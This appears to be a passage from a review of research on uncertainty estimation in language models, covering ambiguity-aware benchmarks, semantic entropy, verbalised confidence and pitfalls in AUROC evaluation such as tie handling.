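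*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three related questions. One version has a single right answer, another has several, and a third is so vague that the only correct response is to ask what the user means. The main measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst ones first. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scores 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several answers, and 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. Asking the model to state its confidence scores higher on the single-answer questions, at 0.61, but falls to 0.26 when several answers are right.

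Information about ambiguity can therefore help predict mistakes. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines uncertainty scores with a signal of how ambiguous each question is and reaches an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The combination helps catch errors, but its AUROC is weak evidence of how well the uncertainty scores themselves measure the model's ignorance.

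The result also depends on who or what marks the answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if another model judges that it and the reference answer imply each other. A correct answer with an extra detail could fail this test. The paper's formula for AUROC also gives no credit for ties. Semantic entropy based on a few samples takes only a few values, and it is zero whenever all the answers mean the same thing, even if the model is repeating a mistake. Suppose half of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones have an entropy of zero. Then 40% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties, and leaving out the usual half credit for ties lowers the AUROC by 0.20.
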